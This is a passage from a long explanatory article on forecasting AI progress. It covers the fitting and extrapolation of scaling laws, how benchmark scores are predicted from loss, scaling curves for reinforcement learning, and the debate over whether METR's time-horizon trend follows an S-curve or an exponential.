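To isolate the ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial points with 2% noise from a curve whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33, then fitted a single power law with a floor. Two fits had penalties within 1% of the minimum, but their estimates of the compute needed at 300 times the measured range differed by a factor of 75. They chose this curve to make the problem visible, so 75 is not a typical figure, but the example shows that a nearly perfect fit can still leave the forecast very uncertain.

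Their program can calculate the range of forecasts from all fits within a chosen distance of the best one. For a formula with three constants, finding each end of the range took under a minute. Doing this precisely enough for the Chinchilla law, which has five constants, required more computing power than they had available, so for now a forecaster would have to rely on a less certain search.

### Tuning the small runs

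The formulas describe the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach with a given amount of data. A small run with a badly chosen learning rate ends with a higher loss, and no fitting method can recover the loss that a better learning rate would have given.

Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning this takes. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. What changed was the number of configurations, or combinations of training settings, that they tried at each scale:

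| Configurations per scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one reliably |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one configuration that good is 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. With 64 tries, it is over 99% for both. Too little tuning makes small models look worse relative to large ones, which can make the curve seem too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

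Two other changes improved predictions once the law was visible. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error of predictions on the largest models by 98%, and tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved it.

All this takes relatively little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A laboratory can therefore do hundreds of runs at the smallest sizes.

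But thorough tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same formula to independent samples, each containing 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but separated farther out because their estimated floors varied greatly. Far enough from the data, each curve is close to its floor, so a comparison of two extrapolated curves depends mostly on those unreliable estimates.

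Lourie and colleagues faced this problem when comparing two language model designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they rescale the numbers passing between layers. Pre-norm was better at every size they tested. When they let each design have its own floor, the extrapolation predicted that post-norm would overtake it at some larger scale, but when both shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most near the data. Their choice seems right, since the predicted reversal depended entirely on an assumption about the floors.

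### Which formulas predict larger runs best

The fairest way to compare formulas is to fit them to smaller runs and see how well they predict larger ones. Three comparisons from 2026 did this, and the Chinchilla law lost in all of them. These are some of the typical errors on held-out runs:

| Comparison | Held-out runs | Chinchilla law | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues | Their own runs, more parameters and data | 5.2% | 0.7% |
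| Videau and colleagues | Farseer, more parameters and data | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Bryant and Liu | Chinchilla, most compute | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Bryant and Liu | Farseer, most compute | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Caballero and colleagues | Chinchilla, larger runs | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The best formula in each row is the one the researchers proposed. The rows cannot be compared with each other because the studies held out different runs and averaged the errors differently. Videau and colleagues held out only three runs in the first row and seven in the second.

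In the broadest test of different formulas, Bryant and Liu compared six on nine sets of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Their own formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. In one of the other two, which held out the highest-compute runs of small language models trained on children's stories, an older formula designed for repeated data had less than half the error of theirs. They also tested an earlier single-input version of the broken power law, which did badly, but not the new formula from Caballero and colleagues. Caballero and colleagues found that their formula was best on eight of nine language tasks in their own comparison. None of these three studies tested all the leading formulas on the same runs.

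The same formula can do well in one comparison and badly in another. The researchers who produced the Farseer runs also proposed a formula with nine constants. On the Farseer runs with the most data, Bryant and Liu found that it had about half the error of the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues found that it had about twice the error, 4.1% against 2.0%. The held-out runs were not identical, but optimisation probably also contributed to the disagreement, because the nine-constant formula's results varied much more from one refit to the next. Comparisons between formulas therefore depend partly on how well each formula was fitted.

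All three winning formulas let the inputs interact, so this is probably a real improvement over the Chinchilla law. It matters most when the runs are unbalanced. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to only low-compute runs, in which either the model or the dataset was small. The Chinchilla law's predictions for their largest runs were off by 14.6% on average, compared with 1.2% for their own formula. The two laws can also imply very different ratios of tokens to parameters when their loss forecasts are similar. When extrapolated to the compute of the largest current models, they give optimal ratios that differ by a factor of 100.

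To find the best split, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest replacing two-input formulas with a small neural network that estimates the loss between measured runs. The network fitted their runs better than the Chinchilla law did. It is a sensible way to fill gaps in a grid, but it has no built-in floor or exponent to constrain its predictions beyond the measured range.

### What to check before trusting a fit

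The most convincing evidence is a prediction published before the large run. Marin, an open research project, did this with its Delphi family of language models. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a forecast from smaller models came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and used about 300 times the compute of the runs behind the forecast. If a tenth of that loss was excess over the floor, a 0.2% error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by only about 14%.

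The smaller Delphi runs are also one of the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits at least 14-fold apart. The successful forecast therefore shows that Marin chose a good curve, but not that the runs ruled out other curves. Alongside the best estimate, a reader should ask for the range of forecasts from fits that are nearly as good and from at least one other plausible formula.

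The spread of the runs matters as well as their number. Many laboratories keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, say at 20. With D = 20·N and equal exponents, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^a)/N^a

so the data can determine only the sum in brackets, and infinitely many pairs of A and B fit equally well. The fit may still predict larger runs at 20 tokens per parameter, but it says nothing reliable about any other ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that Kaplan and colleagues' two-input formula has the same problem. In 183 of 900 fits of that formula, the optimiser left the constants that set the scales for model size and data almost exactly where they had started and moved only the exponents. Checking whether the final constants still match their starting values is an easy way to catch this.

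Readers may also want to ask how many settings the researchers tried for their smallest models, and whether the large run will use the same recipe. Bryant and Liu stress that the constants apply only to one type of model, one source of data and one way of training. A laboratory that switches to a better optimiser or cleaner text after fitting its curve needs new small runs, because the old floor and exponents may no longer apply.

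## From training loss to useful abilities

Marin's forecast of its largest model's loss was off by only 0.2%, but an error that small can still hide a large change in what a model can do. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a calculation, and a smaller model usually gets it wrong, giving the right answer a probability of 10%, while a larger model gives it 90%. This improvement alone lowers the average loss by ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.0022. If the loss is around 2, that is a change of about 0.1%, half the size of Marin's error.

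### Predicting scores from loss or compute

The common remedy is to fit two curves. One predicts loss from compute. The other predicts a test score from loss, and is usually a logistic curve that starts at the score expected from random guessing. Many researchers measure the loss only on the correct answers to the test's questions, which leaves out most of the irrelevant tokens.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for its Llama 3 model. Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and related their compute to their loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then related that loss to accuracy and forecast the score of a model trained with 3.8×10^25 operations. The forecast was only slightly too low. For the step from loss to accuracy, Meta also used data from its older Llama 2 models, which had used more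 compute than the small models, so this step required less extrapolation than the first.

The second step can magnify an error in the first. As an invented example, take a four-choice test on which

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 2.1)))

A loss of 2.00 gives a score of 79.8%, and a loss of 2.04 gives 73.4%, so a 2% error in the loss becomes an error of more than six points in the score.

OpenAI had already made a forecast that skipped the loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions, one of GPT-4's final loss and one of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. For the second, OpenAI went straight from compute to pass rate with

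average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(-k)

OpenAI recorded its forecasts of GPT-4's coding performance before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models almost never solve such problems, so pass rates on them are very hard to measure. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

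Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a similar formula on twelve benchmarks, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. Their forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on school mathematics. They argue that the direct method beats the two-step one because errors have only one stage in which to build up. But they tested it over a much shorter range than the companies did:

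| Forecast | Quantity | Compute relative to the largest fitted run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss | At least 10,000 times |
| GPT-4 | Coding pass rate | At least 1,000 times |
| Llama 3 | ARC Challenge score | 3,800 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve benchmark scores | Up to 6.7 times |

The long-range successes are impressive, but each company showed detailed results for very few tests and may have picked ones that behaved well.

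### How often the trends are usable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at a whole collection of tests instead. They took published results on 46 tasks from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who had trained models of several sizes on different collections of web text. For each task, they checked whether the scores followed a simple curve such as

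score = a·e^(cL) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 39% is a rough figure. Lourie, Hu and Cho gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so someone else might sort the borderline tasks differently. They also counted tasks that followed an S-curve as irregular, because those are hard to extrapolate. Some of the scatter surely comes from the tests themselves. One task has only 103 multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing right, so a model that guesses will often score four points above or below 25% by luck. A longer test would reduce this noise, but noise does not explain why some scores fall as models improve.

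Small changes in setup could also reverse a comparison. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on the web collection C4 and others on another, RedPajama. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models seemed to do better at a given loss on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed better. The models and their CoQA scores were the same both times.

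They then compared ten tasks that a second research group had also used. On a test of common sense, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. One task was dropped from the main analysis because a widely used version of it contained wrong answers. A careful forecaster could therefore find and fix the causes of at least some of these irregularities.

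### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss is a much better guide when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They varied the data, model size, tokenizer, training settings and architecture, including both Llama and Mamba, two designs that process text in very different ways. Only the data had a large effect on the relation between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to test questions. These four models each had about 420 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens:

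| Model | Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The two Llama models have the same loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, does far better on the test answers. Changing the architecture while keeping the data the same makes much less difference.

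This is good evidence about loss on answers, but a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the problem to the probability that models put on wrong answers. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 5% while its probability for a wrong one rises from 2% to 6%, the loss on the right answer falls a lot, but the model still picks the wrong one.

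In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss and found that pre-norm and post-norm models fell on the same line. They accept that equal loss means equal ability when the data are fixed, but warn that this no longer holds when the data change. The two results by Lourie's groups are therefore compatible. A laboratory can rely on loss to compare two designs trained on the same text, but loss is usually not a reliable way to compare models from different companies or models released years apart, because their training data will also differ.

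Even a perfect loss forecast would leave sizeable errors in the predicted scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used logistic curves to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from the true future loss. The predictions were off by 3.56 points on average. Errors were about four times as large for model families left out of the fitting as for new runs from families included in it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results would lead us to expect some of this error, because Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task to models trained on 24 different datasets.

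Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to make more accurate predictions. It takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run, along with the probability the model gives to each of many words in a sample of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points. When they gave the network only the average of those probabilities, it did worse on eight of ten main benchmarks than a version given only past scores. Averaging seems to remove much of the information that is useful for predicting abilities. However, the network needs data from the start of a run, so it cannot replace a forecast made before training starts.

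### Why steady progress can look sudden

Many tests give credit only when everything is right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake causes failure, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the success rate is about 61%.

The table shows how this could look to a forecaster if every tenfold increase in compute halved the errors per step:

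| Compute | Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.625% | 94% | 73% |

If the forecaster gave the smallest model 100 of the 50-step tasks, there would be a 60% chance of recording no successes. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, although the errors had been falling at a constant rate.

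The right formula makes this predictable. When the error rate e is small, −log(success) is close to 50e, so if e follows a power law in compute, −log(success) nearly follows the same one. This is one possible reason the formula from OpenAI and from Krajewski and colleagues works. Fitted to the first two rows, the formula predicts a success rate of 74% on the 50-step tasks at 10,000 units, close to the 73% in the table. A straight line through the same two scores on a logarithmic compute axis predicts 29%. Fitting the formula requires an accurate measurement of a 0.5% success rate, which takes thousands of attempts.

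Another option is to let the model try each task many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 100 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% becomes about 40%, which is easy to measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that increasing the number of attempts also changes the curve, raising the fitted exponent for compute from 0.12 to 0.38. Halving −log(pass rate), measured above its floor, takes about 300 times the compute with an exponent of 0.12 and about six times with an exponent of 0.38. A forecast for many attempts therefore doesn't show how reliable a model will be on its first try.

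Researchers can also score the steps directly, since a model that cannot finish a problem may still predict many of the right steps. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well 18 reasoning models predicted each next token in solutions written by stronger AI models. A combination of 80 such measures ranked the models on six hard benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation for loss on general web text was only 0.36. Patel and colleagues chose the weights using four benchmarks before testing on the other two, so the method needs some known scores. When used to predict accuracy later in training, at up to 18 times the compute, these measures had about half the error of the alternatives.

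Researchers disagree about how many sudden abilities all-or-nothing scoring can explain. Krajewski and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that apparent jumps can result from the choice of metric. They also cite work by Du and colleagues that links some jumps to real changes once the loss falls below a threshold. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that some jumps remain after researchers change the metric. The 50-step example shows only that a jump can come from steady progress. It also assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, whereas an agent that tests its own work can repair some of them. For anyone who needs the whole task done, the jump from 0.5% to 61% is real whatever caused it, and a better metric only gives them more warning.

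### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Loss on ordinary text says little about what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so researchers have begun fitting curves to the scores themselves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, and C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the score rises. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

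Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its progress on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable first 1,500, and continued the run to 100,000. The later scores followed the prediction closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and refitting to the entire run gave 0.655. From three repeated smaller runs, they estimated an error margin of 0.02.

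A power law with a ceiling did much worse. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the same range, it put the ceiling at 1.0, and when they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, it gave 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 from both starting points. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to later data, from about 30,000 GPU-hours on.

That ceiling of 0.645 applies to one model and one way of training it, so a forecaster would be wrong to treat it as the limit of reinforcement learning. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, so a laboratory that chose between the recipes on early results would have picked the worse one. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning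 compute.

The test also only doubled the compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. The choice of curve matters much more over that distance. Suppose B is 1.7, about what they found, and someone extends a straight line from C_mid on a logarithmic compute axis. At twice the compute, the line predicts 79% of the total gain and the S-curve predicts 76%. At ten times the compute, the line predicts 148%, which is impossible, and the S-curve predicts 98%.

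Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line and the S-curve on real runs. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some coding problems. Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly impossible to tell apart. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve had predicted. They also prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas are good approximations over a short range. A close fit to either is therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling is near.

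Their forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had used an easier test, measuring progress on held-out problems of the same kind as those used in training. Even they found that runs with small batches (few problems per update) could stop improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

Whether a model appears to improve also depends on how many attempts it gets. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training often raised the success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the untrained model rarely solved, the mathematics-trained Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Extending a curve of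 single-attempt scores therefore forecasts how reliably a model solves problems, while the range of problems it can solve at all may be growing or shrinking.

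## Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Khatri and colleagues could check the ceiling they had fitted to a reinforcement-learning run by continuing the run. Someone forecasting AI progress as a whole has only one history to work with, which may be the start of a long exponential or the lower part of an S-curve. The two curves look so alike early on that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same chart.

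### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Far below its ceiling K, the logistic curve y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))) is almost the same as the exponential

E = K·e^(b(t − t₀))

Dividing the first by the second gives

y/E = 1 − y/K

so the curve falls short of its own early exponential by a fraction equal to its current share of the ceiling. It is 10% short at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% short at the inflection point. If the early doubling time is 131 days, METR's estimate for time horizons since 2023, the curve is 1% short 29 months before the inflection point, 10% short 14 months before and 25% short seven months before.

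The next table follows four curves with the same early exponential, which has now reached a time horizon of 12 hours. The values are in hours:

| Ceiling | Now | Four doublings later | Eight doublings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 | 66 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 161 | 754 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 188 | 2,350 |
| None | 12.0 | 192 | 3,072 |

The lowest and highest of these curves differ by about 11% today, but in less than three years they will differ by a factor of more than 30.

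A forecaster who knew the early exponential exactly could calculate the ceiling by dividing the current value by its percentage shortfall from that exponential. A 5% shortfall means a ceiling 20 times the current value. But if the shortfall could be anywhere from zero to 10%, the ceiling could be as low as ten times the current value, or there could be no ceiling.

Time horizons are much less precise than that. In a note on their limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. At its inflection point, a logistic curve is half as high as the exponential it followed early on, so a measurement that was double the true value would fall on the exponential. An error of the usual size in one model's result can therefore hide all of the slowdown up to the inflection point.

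Several models together give better evidence than one, since independent errors partly cancel. METR also says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. But the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same points, and a slightly lower growth rate can account for much of a gentle bend. Errors that affect only the newest models don't average out. When METR (2026) corrected the mistake in its fitting procedure in March, recent horizons fell by up to 20% and older ones by less. Someone who mistook a 20% drop for a real shortfall would have inferred a ceiling only five times the current horizon.

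### Ceilings that earlier forecasters fitted

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910, in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States since 1790*. The fit gave an inflection point in April 1914 and a ceiling of about 197 million people. Here is how the curve compares with later censuses, in millions:

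| Year | Logistic curve | Census |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |

The population passed the estimated ceiling in the late 1960s and reached 331 million in 2020, but the forecast was very good for about 30 years. Extending the growth rate of 1790 to 1860 would have given about 455 million people in 1950, three times the actual number. Pearl and Reed were right that growth was slowing, which made their forecast useful in the medium term even though their ceiling was far too low. They also had better data than most people who fit ceilings, because the population in the last census they used was already 47% of their estimated ceiling.

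The mathematician William Feller questioned whether such fits were evidence for the logistic formula. In *On the Logistic Law of Growth and Its Empirical Verifications in Biology* (1940), he showed that other S-shaped curves fitted the same growth records as well or better. He added in a later textbook that researchers had fitted logistic curves to both the height and the weight of plants and animals, though the two cannot both be logistic if weight rises roughly as the cube of height.

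The choice of S-curve matters because different formulas put the inflection point at different shares of the ceiling. A logistic curve reaches it at 50%, but a Gompertz curve, which flattens more gradually, reaches it at about 37%. If US population growth had peaked at 98.6 million people, as Pearl and Reed calculated, a logistic curve would have implied a ceiling of 197 million and a Gompertz curve one of 268 million. So even a forecaster who dates the inflection point correctly can get the ceiling badly wrong. (The country has passed 268 million too.)

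In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure how much error to expect when the logistic formula is right. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

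This is reassuring when a process has clearly passed its inflection point. It is much less useful for AI, because nobody can tell whether the data cover half of the range without knowing the ceiling, and the measurements are off by a factor of two rather than 10%.

### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's chart might already have passed its inflection point. They fitted a logistic sigmoid (a type of S-curve) to the horizons and release dates of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025.

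The date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon then adds 16 to the total, while predicting 176 minutes for one with a 160-minute horizon adds 256. The 10% error counts 16 times as much as the twofold one, so the newest models largely determine the curve.

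A logistic curve with that inflection date can be roughly reconstructed from METR's estimates at the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour) and GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes). It levels off at about three and a half hours and gives GPT-4, in March 2023, a horizon of about seven seconds, although METR measured about four minutes. The gap is trivial in minutes, but the curve is too low by a factor of about 35. METR's errors are also roughly proportional to the horizon, so the logarithmic scale suits these data much better.

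Ge and colleagues had a second model with an argument behind it. They thought that AI companies had kept growth going by adding a new technology, training models to reason at length, just as gains from larger models and more data were running out. They wrote this as

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve in the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. The fitted curve for base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The one for reasoning had its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

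They also proved a result about a simpler model, the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so four components that each grow at 10% a year make the product grow at about 40%. As the components level off one by one, the rate drops to about 30%, 20%, 10% and finally close to zero. With a fixed set of components, growth continues for a long time but must eventually stop. To sustain the original rate, researchers would need to keep adding new components.

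This is a sensible account of how a series of S-curves could produce an exponential, and it identifies the real disagreement, which is whether researchers will find anything else as valuable as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that fitting curves cannot answer this. Their method would have had the same limitation before September 2024. With no reasoning models in the data, the formula would have had only a base term and forecast a plateau far below what models soon achieved.

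The comparison of errors in the paper is weak evidence for either sigmoid model. These are the average squared errors for five curves:

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The formula in the last row becomes a plain exponential like METR's when γ₂ is almost zero, so a fit that minimised the error in the table could not have done noticeably worse than METR's 340. The formula did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted all three two-part formulas to models' passes and failures on individual tasks. METR fitted its line to logarithms, so only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error in the table. If the horizons are in minutes, the sigmoid's typical error is about five minutes, compared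 with 18 for METR's exponential. When the newest horizons are uncertain by a factor of two, a curve that comes within five minutes of them is mostly following noise.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list four limitations: they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them, their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, and they assumed without testing that base ability and reasoning multiply. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

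### What later models did

On 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the paper came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its website with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which fit poorly with the single sigmoid. The interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this one model did not rule out a ceiling of three and a half hours. A week before the paper, METR (2026) also published estimates from its enlarged task suite, which put the horizon of GPT-5 itself at about three and a half hours and raised that of Opus 4.5 by 11%.

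Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper. METR eventually estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and even the lower limit of 5.3 hours is well above three and a half hours. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the forecast first in a list of premature S-curves, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates.

Exponential forecasts were also too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from 14 January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. But this is hard to judge because the horizon estimates are noisy. Lee points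 out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The version with separate base and reasoning curves is harder to check because it predicted a plateau only from mid-2026. By then, METR's old tasks could no longer measure the best models. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November on METR's new, longer tasks. This counts against a general plateau, but nobody can plot the new results directly on the February curve because the tasks changed.

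The failure of the February curve rules out a ceiling of a few hours. It is very little evidence about a ceiling of 1,000 hours, which would have made almost no difference to any horizon METR has measured. *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, still claims that the inflection point has passed. Its call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts has held up much better than that claim.

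### METR's case against a logistic fit

METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no slowdown, and a logistic fit to data from only the left side of the curve is unstable, because small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Doubling times support the claim that there was no slowdown. At its inflection point, a logistic curve has half its original percentage growth rate, so the doubling time should be about twice as long as at the start. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This shortening is good evidence that the whole record doesn't follow a single logistic curve with an inflection point in mid-2025. These figures don't rule out a ceiling ten times the mid-2025 level, since the growth rate would have fallen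 by only 10%.

METR also doesn't build the straight line into its estimates. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons. When they estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them into human working time, the results almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale.

The instability of the ceiling is METR's stronger reason, and a separate reanalysis backs it up. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's newer data. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and a quadratic to growth that speeds up. The power law could do either but came out speeding up, and the saturating curve had a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. These are the average dates at which each one reached two very long 50% horizons, with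 95% intervals:

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

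Each interval was calculated assuming its own shape is right, so none accounts for the possibility that another shape is. Moss says the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. A commenter from METR replied that the data back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slight acceleration. Moss then added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none closely followed a visible kink in the data.

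Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. Fitting it to the data barely moved that date from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it. The data are as uninformative about a singularity as about a plateau, so anyone who rejects fitted plateaus for this reason should be equally wary of fitted singularities.

METR's choice therefore makes sense for forecasts a few doublings ahead. If the ceiling is at least ten times the forecast value, leaving it out causes an error of 10% or less, which is small compared with the measurement noise. Including a badly estimated ceiling can cause a much larger error, as it did in the February forecast. But readers may extend an exponential with no stated end date to 125-year tasks, where the unknown ceiling may matter more than anything else.

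Longer tasks may not settle the question either. Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond the current 30-hour limit, difficulty might rise unusually fast or slowly with the time a task takes humans. If it rose fast, time horizons would level off even while the models' abilities kept improving as before, and the tasks would be the cause of the S-curve on the chart. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may eventually give up time horizons in their original form, and many of the possible replacements would not use human hours. The series might then end before it reached any ceiling.

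### How long an unexplained trend lasts

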